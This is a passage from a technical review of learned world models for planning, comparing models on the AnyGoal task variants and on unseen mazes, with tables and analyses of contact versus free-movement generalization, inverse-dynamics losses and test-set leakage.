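2. At least 95% of the test values lie within the 99th percentile of the training data's Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for the spread and correlation of the data.
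3. At least 95% of the test values lie where the training data are reasonably dense. The benchmark estimates the density with a smoothed histogram and sets the threshold at the 1st percentile of the density at the training points.

All eight test tasks passed for every factor. The thresholds allow up to 5% of a test set to lie in sparser regions than almost all of the training data, so a few test values could still be unfamiliar.

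The joint density check shows whether the test set's combinations of action and state are rare in the training data. It joins the action, the agent's state and the state of any object or target into one vector, estimates the density of such vectors in training, and reports the share of test vectors whose density is above the 1st percentile of the training vectors' densities. A low share is desirable here because it means that many test combinations are rare. The vectors have 4 to 33 dimensions, and density estimates in 33 dimensions are rough, so the check detects rare combinations more reliably than it measures how rare they are.

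The check does not require them to be absent. *Back to the Features* (2025) describes the standard Push-T training set as 18,500 replays of expert trajectories with various levels of noise. The Push-T demonstrator is therefore closer to the 95% case than the 100% case, and the training data contain at least some information about what other actions do.

### The eight variants and the eight models

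AnyGoal starts from four existing tasks. TwoRoom and Push-T were described earlier. In Insert-Peg, a simulated arm puts a peg into a slot, and in Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it elsewhere. Each task has one variant in which the agent only has to move freely, and all except TwoRoom also have one or two in which it must handle an object. Nam and colleagues provide 400 test episodes for each variant.

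| Original task | Variant | What the agent must do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | TR-Route | Follow a triangular route through a waypoint instead of heading for the door | Free movement |
| Push-T | Avoid-T | Reach one of four corner regions without touching the block | Free movement |
| Push-T | Stack-T | Lay the block's head over the goal shape, turned the opposite way | Contact |
| Push-T | Antigoal | Push the block away from its usual goal and into a corner region | Contact |
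| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the target box without touching the peg | Free movement |
| Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and carry it through a waypoint to a new place | Contact |
| Cube | Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Free movement |
| Cube | Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by opposite edges instead of parallel faces | Contact |

Five world models work from images. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor WM learn their own latent vectors and use the same type of encoder and predictor, but Sensorimotor WM also trains its encoder to recover the action from two consecutive images. DINO-WM predicts the latent vectors of DINOv2, a large, frozen image encoder. DriftWorld generates future images directly in a single pass. IRASim generates compressed video with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a prediction step by step, and then decodes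 the video into images.

The other three models are oracle-state predictors, which receive the true physical state instead of images, so vision errors cannot explain their failures. One uses LeWorldModel's predictor, another attaches the action to its input the way DINO-WM does, and the third is a small version of DriftWorld. Their input ranges from two numbers in TwoRoom to 33 in Insert-Peg.

Nam and colleagues trained or downloaded a version of each model for each original task and tested it on the variants without further training. All eight models use the same planner, with LeWorldModel's Push-T settings, which makes their results easier to compare. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *stable-worldmodel* that comparison had been hard because at least five recent projects had each written their own version of the cross-entropy method. Each test takes a start and goal 25 steps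 apart from one recorded episode of the variant and allows 50 steps, enough for two plans. In the Push-T family, the agent succeeds if the combined position error of pusher and block is under 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees.

### Success on the original tasks and the variants

The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. The last three columns are the oracle-state predictors.

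| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor WM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | LeWorldModel-style | DINO-WM-style | DriftWorld-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89.3 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
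| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Antigoal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Insert-Peg | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 35.3 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| Cube | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 10.7 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
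| Cube-Hop | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 6.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 78.7 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 18.7 |

With oracle-state predictors, success stayed level or rose from the original task to the free-movement variants in all 12 comparisons, and it fell on the contact variants in all 12. A model given the true state can apparently reuse what it has learned about movement in new combinations, but not what it has learned about contact.

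Nam and colleagues attribute this to the form of the dynamics. In free movement, the next state is roughly a function of the current state plus a function of the action, $z_{t+1}=f(z_t)+g(a_t)$, so a model can learn the effect of moving left in one place and use it in another. In contact, the effect of the action depends on the state. The same push slides the block or spins it, depending on where the pusher touches it. Nam and colleagues prove that recombination can still succeed in contact if each factor depends on only a few others and training covers those smaller combinations. Cube-Diagonal is arguably more than a recombination, since the edge grip creates a kind of contact absent from the original task.

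The image-based models show the same weakness in contact. Their success fell in 17 of 20 comparisons, and two of the three exceptions are IRASim scores that were already close to zero. In free movement, success fell in nine comparisons, rose in nine and stayed the same in two. Avoid-T caused the largest falls. LeWorldModel dropped from 84.7% to 27.3% and DINO-WM from 74.0% to 11.3%, while DriftWorld never succeeded. Sensorimotor WM held at 85.3%, and is the only image-based model whose success did not fall on any free-movement variant.

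Differences of under about ten points in the table could be chance, because each score seems to come from only 150 episodes (nearly all the percentages are multiples of two thirds of a point). IRASim's scores on Push-T and Insert-Peg are also too low to fall much. Its drop from a base score of 5.3% to 0% on Avoid-T is therefore weak evidence about recombination.

### Very large error ratios

Nam and colleagues also measured prediction error on recorded episodes and divided it by the error on the original task. Some of these ratios were very large for the oracle-state predictors in contact variants. Over 25 steps in Cube-Diagonal, the LeWorldModel-style predictor's error was 842 times its error in Cube, and the DINO-WM-style predictor's was 1,202 times. The DriftWorld-style predictor's error was 0.46 times its error in Cube.

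The ratios make the three predictors look more different than they are, because a large ratio can mean that the model was almost perfect on the original task. The first two have base errors of 0.0005 and 0.0004, and the third has one of 0.46. Multiplying each base error by its ratio gives errors on Cube-Diagonal of about 0.41, 0.44 and 0.21, so the two "catastrophic" errors are only about twice as large as the "improved" one. Planning success on the variant was similar for all three, between 11% and 19%.

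Contact and free movement also differ less clearly in prediction than in planning. In Cube-Hop, a free-movement variant, the DINO-WM-style predictor's error rose 181-fold over 25 steps, although its planning success rose from 20.7% to 58.0%.

### Action sensitivity

To find out whether a model uses the action at all, Nam and colleagues hold the state fixed, replace the recorded action with others, and measure how far the model's representation moves. For a state $s$ with recorded action $a$, the action sensitivity is

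$$S_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}}\bigl\lVert\phi_\theta(s,a)-\phi_\theta(s,a')\bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}$ is a fixed set of replacement actions and $\phi_\theta$ is the representation inside the predictor or at its output. In the example of the agent on a line, the action-ignoring predictor scores 0. The true rule scores 1 with $\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}=\{+1,-1\}$, because one replacement changes nothing and the other moves the prediction by 2.

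Each set contains nine actions from within the range of the training data. In TwoRoom and Push-T, they form a grid of directions with a zero action in the centre. Choosing actions for Insert-Peg was harder because each one consists of five motor commands whose effect on the hand is not obvious. Nam and colleagues ran recorded commands from a typical state and chose nine that moved the hand to evenly spaced points.

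By this measure, LeWorldModel's predictor was less sensitive in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour. In TwoRoom, experts head for the doorway, and in Push-T they approach the block before pushing it. In Insert-Peg they carry the peg towards the slot, and in Cube they move mostly up and down when the gripper is low. We would expect this pattern if the model had partly learned the demonstrator's habits, although the predictor kept some sensitivity in these regions.

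Low sensitivity might also be correct, because an action that pushes an agent against a wall has little effect. For Push-T, *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives the pusher's position after a 30-step plan as $p_{30}=Az+b(s_0)$, where $z$ is the sequence of actions, $s_0$ the pusher's starting position and velocity, and $A$ a fixed matrix. The same change of plan therefore moves the pusher equally far wherever it starts, so the pusher's own motion cannot explain why sensitivity is lower from some starting points. But near the block, a change of action can also move the block, so the scene should respond more there than in open space. Nam and colleagues' measure does not separate this real difference from a learned habit. One way to do so would be to run the same replacement actions in the simulator, encode the resulting images, and compare the spread of the encodings with the spread of the model's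 predictions.

### Why LeWorldModel failed on Avoid-T and Sensorimotor WM did not

The oracle-state results make LeWorldModel's failure on Avoid-T a less clear example of a model predicting what the demonstrator usually does. A predictor of the same design, trained on Push-T with the true state, succeeded in every Avoid-T episode. The training data were therefore informative enough for free movement, and LeWorldModel's failure depended on having to learn from images.

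Prediction error also suggests that LeWorldModel was not just predicting a move towards the block every time. On recorded Avoid-T episodes, its error five steps ahead was only 1.42 times its error on Push-T. We might expect a larger rise if it had ignored the actions. Sensorimotor WM's ratio was slightly higher, at 1.59, yet its planning did not suffer. But a latent predictor's error is measured against its own encoder's vectors, so a small error is weak evidence if those vectors barely encode the pusher's position.

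Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that this can happen. Suppose two actions from the same state lead to visibly different outcomes, but the encoder gives both outcomes the same vector. The predictor can then forecast that vector perfectly for either action, so its loss is zero although the difference between the actions has vanished. An inverse model, which has to work out the action from the vectors before and after it, cannot do so well. If the two actions occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, its squared error per action coordinate is at least

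$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d_a}\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2 ,$$

where $d_a$ is the number of action coordinates. For the agent on a line, this comes to $0.95\times0.05\times4=0.19$, the same as the training error of the predictor that ignores the action.

Sensorimotor WM includes this inverse error in its training loss. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train the encoder on

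$$\mathcal L=\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\hat a_t-a_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the inverse model's guess from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. An encoder that discards the effects of the action pays for it in the second term. This probably helps to explain the result on Avoid-T, but the comparison with LeWorldModel changes other things too. Sensorimotor WM has no SIGReg term, and in AnyGoal it receives one past frame where LeWorldModel receives three.

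Shi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by adding the inverse loss to LeWorldModel and leaving the rest of the training objective unchanged. The added loss raised average success on ordinary Push-T from 72.2% to 87.5%. With the training episodes rendered in 24 different appearances, it raised success from 9.1% to 77.2%. A matched version of the improved model scored 75.5%. Its success fell to 21.1% when they stopped the inverse loss from changing the encoder, and to 9.4% when they shuffled the action labels. The gain therefore depends on teaching the encoder which action caused which change. However, the starts and goals all came from the training trajectories, so the experiment does not test recombination.

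The inverse loss can fail if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, because the inverse model can then predict the action from that state alone. In Push-T, the demonstrator's actions do vary. In Shi and colleagues' improved model, a small network could explain about 25% of the variance in the action from a single encoded frame, but 85% from the change between two frames.

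A second limit may explain why Sensorimotor WM did so badly in contact. In Push-T, the pusher's movement is usually enough to reveal the action, so the inverse loss does little to make the encoder represent the block precisely. In simple scenes of moving dots, Ivashkov and colleagues found that the encoder kept the dots that the action controlled and dropped a dot that moved on its own. On Stack-T, where success depends on the block's exact position and angle, Sensorimotor WM scored 32.0%, below both LeWorldModel and DINO-WM.

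A simpler explanation for DINO-WM's collapse on Avoid-T may be that Nam and colleagues used a version without proprioceptive input, the agent's direct measurement of its own position. The original design can take this input, and Avoid-T depends almost entirely on knowing where the pusher is, so the full system may not collapse there. *DINO-WM* (2024) also reports 92% success on Push-T, against 74% in AnyGoal.

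### Unfamiliar images and harder tasks

Recombining familiar factors can also produce unfamiliar images. A pusher in one corner and a block in another may form an image unlike any in the encoder's training data, even if both positions appear there separately. An image-based model can then fail because of an error in its encoder, even if its predictor works correctly.

TwoRoom allows a test without this problem, because only the agent's position changes and TR-Route uses familiar positions. Three of the five image-based models, LeWorldModel, DriftWorld and IRASim, planned worse on TR-Route, losing between 9 and 17 points. Sensorimotor WM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%, so Nam and colleagues' description of planning as getting worse for the image-based models doesn't hold for those two. Yet over 25 steps, every model's prediction error was lower on TR-Route than on TwoRoom. LeWorldModel's encoder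 seems to keep the agent's position, since Maes and colleagues could recover it from the latent vector almost perfectly. If LeWorldModel's drop is more than chance, the cause is more likely the predictor or the way distances in latent space guide the planner.

The variants also differ in difficulty from the original tasks. Cube requires a grasp and Cube-Hop does not, which is enough to explain how an oracle-state predictor's success rate could rise from 30.0% to 95.3%. Extract-Peg and Stack-T may be harder to plan than the tasks they came from, because few action sequences lead to the goal. Success could then fall even if the model's predictions were as good as before.

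Planning with the true simulator would show how much of each fall comes from difficulty, but Nam and colleagues did not test this. Their oracle-state predictors receive the true state but still learn the dynamics. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports that planning with the true simulator on the original tasks succeeded in 100% of 50 TwoRoom episodes, 96% in Push-T and 94% in Cube. The settings differ from AnyGoal's, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a sampling planner can solve these three tasks when its predictions are right.

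The same may not hold for the contact variants, because planning can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner used the exact simulator on 16 tasks and searched five steps ahead. Moving the goal from five steps away to twenty turned 165 successes into failures and no failures into successes. AnyGoal's planner does search as far ahead as its goals, but its 300 random candidates may still miss the few action sequences that turn a block correctly.

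*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a control that would suit AnyGoal. It keeps the trained encoder and the planner, but runs each candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encodes the final image. If success on Stack-T recovered, the learned predictor would be the cause of the failures; otherwise, the cause would be the encoder, the planner's objective or the difficulty of the search.

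## Unseen mazes: recognising a known layout or reading a new one

AnyGoal's variants give the agent new goals in a familiar scene, whereas an unseen maze has walls in new places. A world model can match the new maze to a similar one from training and predict what happened there, or it can infer the walls from the agent's current and past observations. As with the lookup table and the true movement rule, we can distinguish these methods only by testing the model on held-out mazes.

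A model that sees the maze from above can read the walls from a single image, while a model with a first-person view sees only what is ahead and has to remember the rest. With either view, the image encoder may fail first by representing an unseen maze as a familiar one (discussed further in the section on exploration).

### Environment recognition and environment learning

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the two ways, recognising a known layout and reading a new one, for a model that receives a context $C_T$, a record of $T$ observations and actions from the current environment. The network's weights stay fixed, so if its predictions improve as $T$ grows, the improvement must come from the context. The input for the next prediction is $q_t$, which in the simplest case is the current state and action.

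In environment recognition, the model has stored a separate predictor $\hat p_e$ for every environment $e$ in the training set $\mathcal E$, and it uses the context only to judge which of them it is in:

$$\hat p_{\text{ER}}(o_{t+1}\mid q_t,C_T)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\hat p(e\mid q_t,C_T)\,\hat p_e(o_{t+1}\mid q_t).$$

The first factor changes with the context. The second sits in the weights and does not.

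In environment learning, the model never identifies an environment. It accumulates evidence about what followed the same situation earlier in the context:

$$\hat p_{\text{EL}}(o_{t+1}\mid q_t,C_T)=\frac{p(q_t,o_{t+1}\mid C_T)}{p(q_t\mid C_T)} .$$

With few states, this is just counting. If the agent has tried to move right from a cell four times and stayed put every time, the model predicts it will stay put again. A model that also included the general rule of movement could predict what happens in cells the agent has not tried, but the formula alone does not require this.

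### The two error bounds

Wang and colleagues bound the error of each method in an environment $e_0$ outside the training set. They measure error by total variation (TV), which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For recognition, the bound is

$$\text{TV}\le\min\!\left[\frac{\alpha(|\mathcal E|-1)}{3\sqrt T},\;\max_{e_1,e_2\in\mathcal E}\text{TV}(p_{e_1},p_{e_2})\right]+\min_{e\in\mathcal E}\text{TV}(\hat p_e,p_{e_0}),$$

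where $\alpha$ is at least 1 and is largest when two environments are nearly identical but differ sharply in a few places. For learning, with $|O|$ possible observations, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the bound is

$$\text{TV}\le\sqrt{\frac{2|O||S||A|\ln(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}\quad\text{if}\quad T>4|S|^2|A|^2\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The bracket in the first bound covers the risk of picking the wrong stored environment, which falls as the context gets longer. The last term is the best-match error, which remains even when the model has picked the closest stored environment. This term does not contain $T$, since more context can change which stored predictor the model uses but not what is stored. For example, if no training maze has a wall where the new maze has one, another thousand steps of context will not reduce this error.

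Suppose a recogniser has stored two versions of the three-by-three grid, one with the wall in the centre and one with the wall in the middle of the top row. The wall is now in the middle of the bottom row. If the recogniser applies the movement rule with either stored wall, it gets 26 of the 32 pairs of position and action right. A weighted mixture of the two does no better on average, so the error stays at $6/32$, or 0.19.

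For comparison, we assume that a learner that only counts is wrong about every pair it has not yet seen. If the context samples the 32 pairs at random, the expected share of unseen pairs after $T$ steps is $(31/32)^T$.

| Steps of context | Recogniser's error | Learner's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.002 |

The learner overtakes the recogniser after 53 steps. Until then, a roughly similar maze from memory is the better guide.

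The theorem itself gives no useful estimate of when this happens. Take an eight-by-eight grid with 64 states, 4 actions and a failure probability $\delta$ of 5%. The second bound applies only if

$$T>4\times64^2\times4^2\times\ln\frac{4\times64\times4}{0.05}\approx262{,}144\times9.93\approx2.6\text{ million}.$$

Even then, if the agent observes its state directly, the bound guarantees only an error below about 0.33. Much of the 2.6-million-step requirement arises because Wang and colleagues' proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. Under the same assumptions, a Chernoff bound would reduce the requirement to about 19,000 steps. The recognition bound is loose too. With 32,000 training environments, its first term stays above 1, the largest possible error, until the context exceeds 110 million steps.

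The theorem also assumes that the context samples states and actions uniformly and independently, but an agent walking through a maze does not sample them this way. A lower upper bound on the error also does not guarantee a lower error. The theorem is therefore best read as a qualitative guide. More training environments, simpler environments and longer contexts should favour learning, while long training on a few environments should favour recognition because it makes the stored predictors more accurate.

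### A few training environments or thousands

Wang and colleagues first tested these predictions on cart-pole, in which the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the length of the pole. Every training set had 25.6 million steps, but the number of environments ranged from 1 to 8,000.

Models trained on one or four environments predicted well only in environments they had seen. Training on sixteen environments from a wide range of settings gave about the same results as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked best. The model trained on those 8,000 wide-range environments needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the one trained on four. Similarly, in the grid, the model that learns a new layout starts behind the one that recognises a known layout.

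An early checkpoint of the model trained on four environments did clearly better in unseen environments than the fully trained model, although it was less accurate in the four training environments. Early stopping based on validation episodes from those four would not have selected that checkpoint, because the model was still improving on them.

For 130 unseen cart-poles, the researchers also calculated the best-match error directly, by applying the true dynamics of every training environment and taking the smallest error. The largest errors of the model trained on four environments were close to this value. The largest errors of models trained on more environments were below it, so those models cannot simply have been recalling the nearest environment.

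The maze experiment used first-person images from random mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. Each training set had 320 million images, taken from 10,000-step trajectories through either 128 or 32,000 mazes. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of next-image predictions by L2World, a model that Wang and colleagues built to handle long contexts.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | 1 step of context | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
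|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Seen | 14.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 128 | Unseen | 17.6 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 32,000 | Seen | 20.9 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 32,000 | Unseen | 23.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With 128 training mazes, the error in unseen mazes was 1.3 times the error in seen ones after a single step and 2.8 times after 10,000 steps. We would expect this if the model was recognising mazes, because a longer context helps it identify a maze only if it has stored that maze. With 32,000 training mazes, the gap almost disappeared. The model trained on 128 was still more accurate in the mazes it was trained on, so anyone testing only on seen mazes would have chosen the wrong model.

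The world model from DreamerV3 showed the same effect more strongly. After training on 128 mazes and with 10,000 steps of context, its error was 5.7 in seen mazes and 44.6 in unseen ones. More context even increased its error in the unseen mazes. After training on 32,000 mazes, its error was 6.5 in seen mazes and 6.1 in unseen ones.

Training on many mazes was not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues cut the training trajectories to 100 steps but kept all 32,000 mazes, L2World's error in unseen mazes was 9.3 with the longest context, which is worse than after training on 128 mazes with long trajectories. The advantage of many mazes was also smaller for longer predictions. With the longest context, the model trained on 128 mazes had roughly twice the error of the model trained on 32,000 when predicting one step ahead, but only about 1.3 times the error when predicting eight steps ahead.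 With ten steps of context, the 128-maze model had the lower error at eight steps. Planners depend on the longer predictions, so the one-step table probably overstates how much the extra mazes would help planning.

It is harder to show that the two L2World models use different methods. Both stop improving in unseen mazes after about 1,000 steps, so a plateau alone does not indicate recognition. The mazes also differ in wall textures, cell size, camera height and field of view, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar images rather than unfamiliar layouts.

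Two further tests give weak evidence about whether a model recognises a known layout or reads a new one. Shuffling 20% or 50% of the observations in the context did more harm to the model trained on 32,000 mazes. A model that recognises places can often identify one from jumbled views, but a model building a map needs to know which action led to which view. Wang and colleagues also recorded the model's memory in four unseen mazes that differed only in their walls, and found that trajectories from the same maze formed clusters. The memory therefore seems to hold information about the layout, although this test used only 12 trajectories.

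### Reading the walls from above

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, measured planning success in unseen mazes, which is closer to what an agent needs. Their method, Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), trains an encoder and a latent predictor on trajectories without rewards, then uses model predictive control (MPC) to reach a goal.

The agent is a point that moves through a four-by-four maze. It receives a top-down view of the maze and its own velocity. A generator places walls at random, leaves 50% to 75% of the cells free and ensures that the free cells are connected. Each training set has one million transitions from random actions, divided equally among 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, so sets with more layouts have fewer transitions from each.

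Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five model-free methods, which learn to act without predicting the next state. GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to a goal. GCIQL learns the value of actions for reaching goals, and HIQL adds a second policy that sets subgoals. CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states. HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states. It also learns a policy for moving in any direction through that space.

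In a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials. On 40 held-out layouts, PLDM did best and could navigate them even after training on only five layouts, while the model-free methods failed. The researchers then kept the five training layouts and grouped the test layouts by edit distance, the number of cells that must change to turn a test layout into the nearest training layout. All five model-free methods got worse as this distance grew, but PLDM did not.

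One explanation is that a new wall can change the best route across the whole maze but affects movement only next to the wall. A policy that has learned routes must learn new ones, whereas a planner can use the old rule of movement to work out a new route.

The network's design probably helps as well. PLDM's predictor for these mazes passes small filters over a map of the scene, so its prediction for any spot depends mainly on what is nearby, and a wall affects the prediction in the same way wherever it stands. This builds in much of the true movement rule from the grid example. The model-free methods seem to have kept the standard encoders from their own implementations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of planning. Planning was also slow. In a simpler two-room task, an episode took about 13 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL.

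### A familiar layout with a crossing missing

That simpler task shows that success in unseen layouts does not guarantee success in a familiar one. The wall and its single door never move, and the agent has to reach a goal in the other room. In the normal training data, about 35% of trajectories pass through the door. Sobal and colleagues made a second dataset, also of three million transitions, in which every trajectory stays in one room. The table gives average success over three training runs.

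| Method | Normal data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

PLDM's success rate fell by more than half, though it still did better than the four methods that learn from pairs of states and goals in the same trajectory. Those methods never train on a state paired with a goal in the other room. HILP, which failed on unseen mazes, had no drop in success. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the structure of HILP's latent space lets it join trajectories from the two rooms.

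PLDM's drop is at least partly a coverage failure. The training data come from one layout and include no examples of the agent moving through the gap, whereas the random-maze data included the agent moving through many gaps. PLDM also used a different predictor here, a recurrent network without the built-in locality of the maze version, so we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the missing data and how much from the network's inability to generalise from open floor to a doorway.

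### When a learned model beats replayed experience

An agent can also learn without a model, by training its value estimates on transitions stored in a replay buffer. Those estimates can generalise too, so it is not obvious why a model should generalise better. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which it does.

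Suppose we know the reward function and know that the true, deterministic environment belongs to some class $\mathcal M$. Every environment in the class has an optimal action-value function $Q$, which gives the best achievable return after each action in each state. After observing a dataset $D$, we can narrow down the possible functions in two ways. Let $H_M(D)$ contain the value functions of all environments consistent with $D$. Let $H_B(D)$ contain every value function from the class that satisfies the Bellman equation on the observed transitions,

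$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Young and colleagues prove that $H_M(D)\subseteq H_B(D)$. For some classes and datasets the first set is strictly smaller. If the class includes every possible transition table, the two sets are equal, and the model offers no advantage.

A small example shows how the model can rule out more. A hallway has a red door and a blue door, and we know that either both are open or both are locked. The blue door leads straight to the goal. The red door leads to a side room ten steps from the goal. The long way round from the hallway to the goal is also ten steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting.

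An agent tries the red door and finds itself in the side room. A learner with a model concludes that the blue door must be open as well, but a learner that only checks the Bellman equation cannot. If both doors were locked, trying the red one would have wasted a step and left the agent in the hallway, with a value of $-1-10=-11$. The observed move into the side room also has a value of $-1-10=-11$, so the value function for locked doors still satisfies the equation.

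Young and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks benefit in a similar way, using three-by-three mazes with a goal in the top left corner. Every training set contained all transitions from the eight mazes with a single wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the researchers varied the amount of training data from them. One agent learned values from the recorded transitions, and two others learned them from a model's rollouts, one with 1-step rollouts and the other with 10-step rollouts. The table shows whether, in every cell of the test maze, most of the 30 runs chose a correct action.

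| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay only | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only those on the path to the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only those from the cell furthest from the goal | No | No | Yes |
| None | No | No | No |

The replay agent had data only from the path, so it had never seen what other actions do in the two-wall maze, and it still had preferences from the one-wall mazes that were wrong for the new layout. The model could predict the missing outcomes because the effect of a move depends only on the agent's cell and the cell it is trying to enter, a rule nobody had built into the network.

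The last row shows that a poor policy in an unseen maze does not prove that the world model is poor. Young and colleagues found that the model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly in the two-wall mazes. The agents without data from those mazes failed because every rollout started from a recorded state, so they never practised in the new layout. An agent using MPC could have planned directly from the new state.

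Larger experiments gave similar results. In procedurally generated mazes that changed every episode, agents with a learned model did better than those using replay once the mazes were large enough, and the simplest model had its biggest advantage when data were scarce. In an open grid where each cell's input was a separate label, the model had no shared structure to learn. It could only memorise transitions that the buffer already held exactly, and it fell further behind replay as the grid grew.

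### Hierarchical planners and what their mazes test

Papers from 2026 report large gains in mazes for several hierarchical planners, but only some of the tests use new wall layouts. In these planners, a high-level model predicts many steps at once and proposes subgoals, and a low-level model works out the actions for reaching them.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains on 25 random eight-by-eight mazes and tests on 20 held-out ones, with start and goal separated by a shortest path of 5 to 16 cells. The flat version of PLDM plans at a single level.

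| Method | 5–8 cells apart | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM, hierarchical | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| PLDM, flat | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GCIQL | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HILP | 48% | 20% | 10% |

Both versions of PLDM solved all the short tasks in unseen mazes, so the flat version's fall to 44% probably comes more from distance than from unfamiliar walls. Scores on the training mazes at the same distances would settle this, but the paper reports only held-out ones. The 44% is also uncertain, because in a comparison of model sizes a flat model with the same number of parameters scores 63% on the hardest tasks, which would cut the hierarchical planner's advantage from 39 points to 20. The model-free methods failed outright in the smaller mazes but not here, and at the longest distance HIQL slightly outscored flat PLDM in the main comparison.

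H-JEPA's rise from 18% to 73% is good evidence that hierarchy helps over long distances, but it doesn't show how the model handles new layouts. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) had a simulated four-legged robot walk through a maze. They used one set of tasks to study how success depends on computing power and a separate set of 50 to produce these figures. Using separate sets guards against tuning on the test tasks, but the new tasks are new starts and goals. The paper describes the robot's task as navigating "a maze" and does not claim that the walls differ from those in training.

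Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, ran H-JEPA three more times on 50 tasks of this kind without changing the trained model. It succeeded on 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and the outcome of 48% of the tasks varied between runs because the search began from different random actions. Liu and colleagues also report that their own planner transfers to "unseen" tasks, but an unseen task can lie in a familiar maze. In the summary of *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 135% gain over single-level planning, "particularly in complex, unseen configurations", but do not specify there whether the walls are new.

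### Near-duplicate layouts and tuning on the test mazes

Even a properly labelled set of held-out mazes can leak information from training, for example by including copies of training layouts. Suppose a generator can produce 1,000 layouts, all equally likely, and a researcher draws 200 for training. On average, about 18% of new draws will be exact copies of a training layout, since $1-(1-1/1000)^{200}\approx0.18$. A model that solves every copy by recall but only 20% of unseen layouts would solve about 34% of the new draws.

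Exact copies of training mazes are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to define. Sobal and colleagues' edit distance is a useful start, and their examples show why the threshold matters. They state that all their test layouts are disjoint from the training ones, yet one of their example layouts has an edit distance of 0, which by definition makes it a copy. A score at that distance should count as a score on a training maze.

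Edit distance can also overstate or understate how new a maze is. A rotated or mirrored copy of a training maze can be many edits away from the original, although a model trained with rotated and mirrored images has in effect already seen it. Moving the wall in the three-by-three grid takes only two edits, but it closed the shortest route along the bottom row. It therefore makes sense to report how much the shortest paths change as well as how many cells do.

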